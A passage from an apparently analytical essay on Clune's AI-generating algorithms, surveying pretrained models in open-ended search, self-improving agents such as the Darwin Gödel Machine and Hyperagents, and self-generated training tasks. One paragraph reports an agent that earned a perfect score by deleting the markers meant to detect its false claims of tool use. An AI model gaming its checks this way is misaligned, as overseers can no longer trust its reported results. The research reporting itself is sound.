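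The value claim is also somewhat weaker, because a system that starts by learning from human text is less likely to produce the alien cultures Clune hoped to study, or to show how intelligence can arise from simple beginnings.

### What human records leave out

Human records may also contain little of evolution's work. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At Cotra's figure of $10^{24}$ operations per lifetime, all human thought so far comes to about $10^{35}$ operations, a millionth of her total for evolution. Text and video can record only what people did and thought, so they cover at most that last millionth of the operations.

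The amount of computation evolution used is a poor measure of what it achieved, because much of its search produced nothing useful. What it did achieve before people existed survives mainly in genomes. Cotra puts the information in the human genome at about 750 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. But the genome guides the growth of a brain that can learn from very little data, and a network does not acquire that brain's design by training on what people have written.

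People designed the transformer and its training procedure, which gave language models the substitute for evolution they needed. In-context learning suggests that training on text can recover part of a learning algorithm, but the rest of the shortcut came from human engineering, which is the manual path to AI.

Richard Sutton rejects the shortcut for a related reason. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Patel suggested to him that imitation gives a model a good prior, or initial set of beliefs, on which learning from experience can build. Sutton disagreed. He sees language as "a small veneer on the surface" of abilities that people share with other animals, and thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Squirrels learn by trying things and seeing what happens, without being shown the right action.

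Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No one can work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so young hunters copy their elders, who have inherited what generations learned by trial and error. Sutton accepted the example but considered such learning a small addition to what animals do. Their underlying disagreement was about which part of intelligence is hard to build. Human records contain a lot of that part if it is what separates people from squirrels, but little of it if it is what squirrels already have.

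Sutton also argued that a prior has to be a belief about something that can turn out true or false. A language model imitating text gets no feedback about the right thing to say, so in his view it has no prior. This is a reasonable criticism of pretraining alone, but it doesn't apply to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. In Minecraft, for example, the player either has a diamond pickaxe or doesn't, and a network that had only imitated people turned out to be an excellent starting point for reinforcement learning. Sutton allowed that mathematics is different too, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

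### The bitter lesson

Sutton's historical argument is harder to answer. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to simpler ones that make better use of computation. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to human knowledge and are slow to adopt methods that scale better. Language models use huge amounts of computation but also of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

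This is awkward for Clune, who relied on Sutton's argument in 2019. The trend he described implies that human text might be replaced next, as hand-designed features like HOG and SIFT were. An AI-GA built on a pretrained model would then depend on the kind of human input that the trend eliminates.

Unlike HOG and SIFT, however, which no amount of training could improve, a pretrained network can change in every weight as it trains. If what it learned from people gets in the way, further training can in principle replace it. The remaining danger, which Sutton guessed at, is that researchers will keep adding human data because it keeps helping in the short run.

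On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. He also said he expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton favours. This is a sensible defence of pretraining, but if he is right, the manual path to general AI is faster than the AI-GA path, unless those language models themselves count as AI-GAs.

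Sutton has since described language models less negatively. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he credits them with roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he and Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab, also call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. If they are right, Clune's original bet on simulated worlds is as doubtful as the shortcut of training on human data.

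### Whether imitation gives a good foundation

A model might also copy what people do without acquiring knowledge that further learning can build on. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues question the common belief that larger networks represent the world better. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective by gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be a single piece of knowledge as several redundant ones. It is entangled if abilities that should be separate interfere with each other. For example, a network might learn to add prices and to add distances as two unrelated skills, and then get worse at distances when retrained on prices.

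Benchmarks might not reveal the problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can behave identically on ordinary data but respond differently when someone changes part of the process that generates the data.

Clune had described earlier evidence for a similar idea in 2019. A search with a fixed goal keeps any hack that improves the score, so hacks accumulate. When his group evolved picture-drawing networks under goals that people kept changing, the networks became smaller and more modular. A random change to a network that drew a face tended to have a sensible effect, such as enlarging both eyes or turning a smile into a frown, and was less likely to scramble the image. But the advantage did not always carry over to learning. Networks evolved by searching for novelty adapted to new tasks no faster, although a better representation should have helped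 them.

If the hypothesis holds for large language models, the shortcut saves computation at the start but loses some of that saving later, when an open-ended search has to build on poor representations. Entangled skills would explain the forgetting in the Minecraft experiment, but networks commonly forget when they train on something new, so the forgetting is weak evidence. Language models have kept gaining abilities from training after pretraining, which suggests that fractured representations, if they have them, have not been a serious obstacle so far.

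### Whether the reply is ad hoc

A change to a theory is ad hoc if its only purpose is to protect the theory from contrary evidence. The shortcut reply isn't ad hoc in the crudest sense, since Clune had suggested using human data before GPT-3 appeared. He and his colleagues also tried it on a problem where nobody knew whether it would work, and got agents to make diamond tools for the first time. But someone on the manual path could have predicted the same result by extrapolating from language models, so the success does not favour Clune's account over theirs.

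By calling human data a shortcut, he commits himself to the claim that an open-ended search without any human data would eventually reach the same result. A supporter of the manual path need not accept that claim. If no such search can reach that result, human data are a necessary ingredient.

The Minecraft experiments give a hint about this. Without further training, networks that learned from fewer than about 5,000 hours of play made no crafting tables. Networks made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then fine-tuning on recordings of people building houses. But these networks only imitated people, and could not make up for missing data by searching on their own.

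A proper test would run the same open-ended search several times, starting from models trained on all of the human data, a tenth of it, a hundredth of it and none of it, and record how much computation each run needs to reach a given level of skill. If the computation needed rises steeply as the human data shrinks, but the run without any still succeeds, the reply is correct, and the increase is the amount of computation the shortcut saves. If the run without human data never reaches that level, however much computation it gets, an AI-GA that starts from a pretrained model might still produce general AI, but Clune's 2019 hypothesis that virtual worlds are enough would probably be false.

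## Pretrained models as components of open-ended search

Clune's revised position predicts that researchers who try to build AI-GAs will start from pretrained models, and so far many have. This is partly Clune's own doing, since he co-wrote five of these systems, but researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started from pretrained models. The prediction does not cover how much the pretrained model contributes or whether the search around it adds anything.

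### Making sensible changes to programs

Researchers have used genetic programming to evolve computer programs for decades. The algorithm changes a program at random, tests the result and keeps it if it does well. Most random changes break the program, and a useful change often has to alter several lines at once. If, for illustration, a random edit had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing a given bug, five such fixes would occur together about once in 3.2 million tries.

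In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues replaced random mutation of code with a language model. The model had 300 million weights and had learned from changes programmers made to public software. Given a file and a short note about the kind of change wanted, it wrote an edit a programmer might plausibly have made. In one test, the team put up to five bugs into a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. Random mutation never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The language model could fix them in a single edit. Its success rate fell mainly when the team added the fifth bug, which was of a different kind from the others.

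The team then evolved programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of masses and springs. Such programs were not in the model's training data. The search method, MAP-Elites, sorts designs into 1,728 bins by height, width and mass, and keeps the best robot found for each bin. Each run started from one mediocre hand-written design and tested about a million edits. With most starting designs, the search filled nearly every bin.

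Unlike most later systems, this one also changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning the model on edits the search had accepted made new edits more likely to run, and the robots became better and more varied. In early trials, further rounds of fine-tuning brought diminishing returns. Lehman and colleagues also trained several networks on some 95,000 evolved programs, including one that started from random weights instead of pretraining on code. Even with this training, the network that had not been pretrained on code did worse, and when the team gave it the first half of a program for an unfamiliar wheel-shaped robot, it never produced a valid second half.

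*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) gives the search more control over the size of each change by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights to make small, medium or large changes on request. It edits a description in ordinary language and then translates it into a program. This version of the search found the best-performing programs in their tests.

### Judging which tasks are interesting

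An open-ended learner also needs a way to choose what to learn next. One established method favours tasks on which the learner's success rate is changing, a sign that they are neither too easy nor too hard. But a robot can make steady progress forever on trivial variations, such as new ways of arranging silverware.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to pick out interesting tasks for an agent to learn. They worked in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring ones (such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They gave GPT-3 a list of the tasks that the agent already did well, and it labelled each of the others as interesting or boring. The algorithm then cut the weight of each task labelled boring to a thousandth.

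Agents that practised tasks at random learned 4 of the 105 feasible ones. Choosing tasks by learning progress raised this to 55, and adding GPT-3's judgement raised it to 82. The agents guided by GPT-3 learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. They also learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them, presumably because the skills overlap. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, they learned only 8 tasks instead of 4.

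A filter based on the researchers' definition of "interesting" did about as well as the language model. GPT-3's choices of interesting tasks therefore matched the researchers', at least in worlds this simple. The experiment could not show whether those choices were the best guide to learning, because the researchers had decided which tasks were boring.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the tasks too. A model reads a sample of earlier tasks, some learned and some failed, and describes a new one in words. A model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt, with up to five rounds of corrections if the code fails to run. The system compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not interestingly new. Otherwise, it trains a simulated robot on the task by reinforcement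 learning, and an automatic detector decides whether the robot has succeeded. The system archives the task either way.

OMNI-EPIC's use of code is a big step beyond POET's obstacle courses, since code can in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate, though Faldor and colleagues limited the system to one physics simulator. OMNI-EPIC serves the environments pillar more directly than any earlier system from Clune's group. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that people designed updates the robots' weights, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Each task gets its own specialist, so no single agent learns all the skills.

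### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Other systems use a pretrained model to redesign the learner. Most of them work on agents. An agent is a language model together with an ordinary program that controls what goes into the prompt, which tools the model can use and what happens to its answers. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses one such agent, the "meta agent", to invent others. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice for novelty. The system then tests the new agent on sample problems and adds it to the archive, but the meta agent itself never changes.

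The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent modify itself. Its name refers to a 2003 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The archive begins with a single coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has two tools, one that runs commands and a crude editor that can only replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system goes through four steps:

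1. It chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

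The chance of choosing agent $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of $0.5\times0.2=0.10$. One that solves only 30 percent but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker, unexplored agent.

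On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in software projects, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The best agents had gained a more precise editing tool and now made several attempts and picked the best. They did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent for SWE-bench and much better than the one for Polyglot, but worse than the leading closed systems of the time.

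Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of it removed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, search tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| No search (starting agent) | 20.0 | 14.0 |

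The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that came after. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Self-improvement mattered less, since the search still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot when the original agent made every modification.

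These comparisons have two weaknesses. The table gives no measure of spread for its scores, although three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Spending was also unequal. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

Even the full system tested only 80 new agents, whereas the earlier architecture searches tested thousands of candidates. The problems are too different for an exact comparison, but a search that begins with sensible proposals clearly needs to test far fewer. In this respect, the shortcut reply is right about pretraining.

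The search also exploited its tests. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned a perfect score without fixing the problem, by deleting the markers used to detect the false claims. People had to read the code to discover this.

### Editing the improver

Most successors keep the pretrained model frozen and improve the search around it. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the descendants' performance exactly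 would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original Gödel Machine, but a real system has to estimate that performance.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases an agent's self-edits on comparisons between agents that attempted the same task, rather than on the record of one failure. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves the rules of exploration and keeps the coding agent fixed, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

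The hyperagent is the most informative successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine can improve its ability to improve because its test tasks and its self-modifications are both programming. An agent that got better at poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result. People also wrote the instructions for the step in which o1 diagnoses failures, and the system couldn't change them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and the system can edit all of it.

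They tried it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot. The scores were 0 and 0.21 with the improver frozen, and 0 and 0.12 without the archive.

The zeros exaggerate the contrast. The starting agent scored zero on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. A Darwin Gödel Machine whose diagnosis step people had rewritten for these tasks is a more useful comparison. It scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents. The improver that the system wrote for itself therefore did at least roughly as well as one that people tailored by hand, which modestly supports the trend claim.

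Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had learned something general about improvement. They took improvers that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, froze them, and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best graders scored 0.63, while the original improver's still scored 0. Transferring only the evolved improver gave 0.62, while transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave 0.10. The evolved improvers had added records of which changes worked and notes on what to try next.

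This comes close to Clune's second pillar, since an outer loop produced a better procedure for improving systems. But the procedure consists of code and notes around a frozen network, not a rule for changing weights. Its advantage also shrank. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep changing, systems that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The mathematics graders had started with the same formatting problem as the paper reviewers, so some of what transferred may have been skill at fixing that problem. The paper says that the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

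### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, searches for algorithms and mathematical constructions instead of agents. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system uses methods such as MAP-Elites or separate "islands" of programs to keep the population from becoming too uniform.

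Users still have to describe the problem and provide a starting program and an evaluator. In Clune's terms, they are designing the environment by hand. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months adjusting these inputs because they discovered hidden constraints only once they saw what the search produced.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in scheduling data centres, designing circuits and speeding up the low-level routines that multiply matrices. Faster matrix multiplication can make the next language model cheaper to train, so the search can benefit the kind of model it depends on. However, these speedups do not change that model's architecture or learning algorithm. The same loop could be applied to any of the three pillars if the user asked for, say, a new optimizer and supplied a good way to score candidates.

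### What the searches leave unchanged

| System | What the search changes | What people fixed | Weights of the pretrained model | Closest pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution through Large Models | Programs that build robots | Simulator and measure of success | Fine-tuned on accepted edits | Environments, by making training data |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, worlds and rewards | Simulator, robot and learning algorithm | Frozen | Environments |
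| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | Code of new agents | Meta agent and test problems | Frozen | Architecture, loosely |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Test problems, diagnosis step and choice of parents | Frozen | Architecture, loosely |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the improver | Test problems and choice of parents | Frozen | Learning algorithm, loosely |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Problem and evaluator | Frozen | Depends on the problem |

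The Darwin Gödel Machine fits Clune's first two pillars only loosely, because those pillars were about neural networks, whereas here the network is fixed and the search changes what surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts and so produce a new model, but they left this out because training one takes so much computing. Nested search still requires the heavy computation that held back architecture search, and these systems avoid it by never retraining the pretrained model.

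None of these systems combines all three pillars. OMNI-EPIC generates tasks but does not change the learning algorithm, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor redesign the agent but use fixed sets of tasks. Both the *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* papers propose generating the tasks as a next step. The feasibility claim has support only for its separate parts until someone does this and the system keeps gaining new kinds of skill.

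### How much the pretrained model contributes

A sceptic can object that the pretrained model deserves most of the credit, and in one sense this is plainly true, as Clune would agree. Nobody has shown that the Darwin Gödel Machine could work with random edits, and the bug-fixing test suggests that it would make no progress. The more serious objection is that a better model would make the search unnecessary.

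The experiments that removed parts of the search count against this, because scores differed greatly even though the models stayed the same. Imitations of AlphaEvolve provide similar evidence. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared three open-source systems with matched settings and budgets, and its own search did best on six of nine problems. The search method therefore matters when the model is held constant.

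Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse, putting different models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent. The results point in two directions:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used to test agents in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
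| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude did no better than the older one in the starting agent, but it gained even more from the evolved code. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised the score slightly more than the whole search had, and the evolved code added only about one percentage point to Claude's score. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot the search seems mostly to have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

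They also acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate code around them on current benchmarks. If this continues, much of what such a search finds will soon be obsolete, as will hand-written agents. They expect tools and external memory to remain useful on harder tasks, because a network cannot absorb these into its weights.

Part of the gain may also come from extra computation. The better evolved agents generally use more of it than the starting agent, and making several attempts at each task is bound to help somewhat. A fair comparison would give the starting agent as much computation per task and a simple rule for choosing among its attempts.

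A better test of the objection would repeat the whole search with several generations of frozen models, on the same budget each time. If the gap between the starting agent and the evolved one shrinks as models improve, the search is mainly compensating for weak models, and the lasting gains come from pretraining by the manual path. If the gap grows, that would mean better models make better searchers, which the speed claim depends on.

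### Whether the search stays within human ideas

The other objection is that a model trained on human writing will steer the search towards things people have already thought of. The Darwin Gödel Machine's discoveries fit this description, since programmers had long known that an editor should be able to replace a single passage and that trying a problem several times helps. The starting agent in *Hyperagents* already had such an editor.

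A language model that edits a program repeatedly may also stop producing new variants. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a sequence of edits in which the program changed for a while and then alternated between the same two versions. Random mutation is wasteful, but it doesn't get stuck like this. An archive helps because the search can return to an older program and try another direction, although the same model still proposes the edits.

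However, human-like steps can lead to results that people have not reached. The robots in *Evolution through Large Models* came from a kind of program that the model had never seen. AlphaEvolve has found new algorithms and mathematical constructions, some of them provably correct. In both cases, selection relied on a simulator or an evaluator that gave no advantage to familiar ideas, so it could build up many ordinary edits into something original.

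The danger is greater when the model is also the judge, as in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC. No outside test corrects it if it rejects a task that would have turned out to be useful. This is awkward for researchers in open-ended search, because one of their main arguments is that nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to important ones. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent, which had low-scoring ancestors, is a small example. OMNI keeps a slight chance of practising tasks that the model rates as boring, but OMNI-EPIC discards them.

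Researchers still need some filter, since the number of possible tasks is infinite and most are worthless. The important question is how much a human-trained filter misses, which OMNI's experiments could not measure. Researchers could test this by building a world where some valuable skills depend on practising tasks that look dull to people, then running the search with and without the filter, using the same amount of compute. If the search acquired those skills only without the filter, researchers would need to reduce the model's influence on what an AI-GA learns.

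## Whether models can learn beyond human data from tasks they generate

Filtering out dull tasks is useful only if the learner gains something from the tasks that remain. Clune's environments pillar depends on this, because an AI-GA is supposed to write its own curriculum and keep learning from it after human material runs out. Researchers have tried versions of this approach with walking robots, language models and the game of Go. In 2026 language models also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but it is unclear how much tasks the models had set themselves contributed to those results.

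### Neither too easy nor too hard

POET, an obstacle-course generator from Clune's group, is the simplest example. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes each course by a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses 100 if it falls, and succeeds if it reaches the far end with a score of 230. POET alters a course only after its walker has scored at least 200 on it. It keeps the new version only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and favours courses unlike those it already has.

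Both limits matter because a learner improves by comparing its attempts. Suppose that a task can only be passed or failed, that the learner passes with probability $p$, and that it makes eight attempts. The chance that the attempts include at least one pass and at least one failure is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which is 99 percent when $p$ is 0.5 but less than 8 percent when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. If all eight attempts have the same result, the learner has no reason to prefer one over another.

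POET gives partial credit, so a walker that fails a course can still learn from getting further than before. On hard courses, though, the score can be a poor guide. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same optimizer. The best scores from five tries on each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

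The team also tried a direct curriculum, which started on flat ground and moved towards the target course in small steps, using as much training as POET had used to reach it. This often worked for the easiest of three categories of course but fell well short on the other two. POET had an advantage because it could move walkers between courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of it, placed on a course with stumps, kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of further training. When the team switched off these transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

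These comparisons favour POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. Nobody can tell POET to solve a particular course, so the results don't show that it would beat a good curriculum on a problem chosen in advance. They do show that the useful route to a skill can include tasks no one would have put in a curriculum for it. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up paper, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

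### A language model that writes its own exercises

Tasks written as programs can be far more varied than obstacle courses. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to write tasks as code, but that model does not learn from them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming exercises it wrote itself, with no questions written by people.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program squares a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 10. In one type of exercise, the model has to predict the output from the program and the input. In another, it has to find an input that gives 10, so $-3$ is also correct. In the third, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen. The system runs the code in Python to produce the right answers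 and to check the model's. It rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky modules or gives a different result when run again.

The same model proposes exercises and solves them. As a solver, it earns a reward for a correct answer. As a proposer, it earns a reward that depends on $\bar r$, the share of its own attempts at the exercise that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

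With eight attempts, an exercise that the model solves six times gets a reward of 0.25, one it solves once gets 0.875, and one it never solves gets 0. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to exercises that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

They tested the method on several open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The scores are averages over benchmarks that people wrote:

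| Starting model | Code before (%) | Code after (%) | Mathematics before (%) | Mathematics after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

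The models improved more at mathematics than at coding, although every exercise was about code. The larger Coder models also improved more, while the smallest stopped improving early on exercises like those in its training. The method therefore depends heavily on the model it starts with. Zhao and colleagues began with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and say that even this was unnecessary. But starting with so little was possible only because the model had already learned to write Python from human code.

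When both methods started from the general version of Qwen2.5, training on 57,000 human-selected questions worked slightly better than Absolute Zero's unlimited supply of self-generated ones. The previous best comparable model trained on human-selected questions had an overall average of 48.6, while Absolute Zero reached 46.8. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-weight Coder model reached 50.4, but it started from a different model.

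Another test bears directly on Clune's third pillar. When the team trained the model only to solve exercises, not to propose them, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Learning to propose better exercises therefore accounted for about a fifth of the seven-point gain. Using only one of the three types of exercise lowered the average by 3.5 points. The types of exercise, which people had designed, mattered more than training the model to propose them, although differences this small could partly be noise.

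### Counting what a model can solve

Absolute Zero is a form of reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Many people took its success to mean that models could teach themselves new ways of reasoning, such as checking and revising their own work. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the pretrained model could already do these things, and that reinforcement learning only made it do them more often.

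Their evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this chance is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, testers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a correct one. For four attempts with one success, pass@2 is $1-3/6$, or 50 percent.

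On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the easy problem in 30 percent of attempts and the hard one in 2 percent before training. After training, it solves the easy one in 90 percent of attempts and the hard one in none. Its pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent. But in 100 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly solve the easy problem and would have an 87 percent chance of solving the hard one, so its pass@100 is about 93 percent. The trained model's pass@100 is 50 percent. Training has made the model more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

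Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, code and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, one original model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The pattern held less strictly for code, where a trained model solved at least one problem that the original had not.

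Guessing doesn't account for all of the untrained models' successes, even though the answers to competition problems are often small numbers. The team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes in a set of school mathematics problems and found that the untrained model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. Guessing also can't explain the results on code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

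Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did raise its results at every $k$. In these experiments, new abilities came from the stronger model's solutions and not from practice. If this is true in general, generating endless tasks would make an AI-GA that starts from a pretrained model more dependable, but would not give it abilities beyond those that pretraining had already made possible.

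### Replies from longer and better training

Defenders of reinforcement learning replied that the training had been too short. The best-known version of this reply comes from the developers of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), who argue that long, carefully controlled training expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training that presents problems in a planned order.

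Training for longer does not help by itself. When Yue and colleagues trained a model for 450 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent and was still falling when training ended. If prolonged training works, it must be because of the controls used with it.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests which controls matter. It points out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost never fail it 256 times in a row, since the chance is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $10^{-15}$. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, which can make it lose solutions to other problems. Most ordinary training is on problems like this. On two hard benchmarks, the last three quarters of a training run raised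 pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6.

They also found problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts but that it could solve after some training. More problems went from solved to unsolved, so the total number solved fell, which hid the gains. Some of these changes could be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. They got better evidence by changing the training. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight practice attempts, its pass@256 on the hard benchmarks rose above the original's.

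Those updates include no correct answers. They only make the model less likely to repeat its mistakes, which makes other solutions more likely, and the model might already have been able to write those. Even this result is therefore compatible with a weaker form of Yue and colleagues' view. The gains from the team's full method were also modest. On one set of 30 competition problems, the trained model solved three more than the original, and on the other benchmarks it roughly matched the original at 256 attempts.

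*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) replies more generally that training builds new abilities by improving simpler ones until the model can combine them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem more than a third of the time. Every step was already within its ability, but pass@256 for the whole problem would go from under 1 percent to nearly 100. Difficult reasoning is often like this, which makes it hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one.

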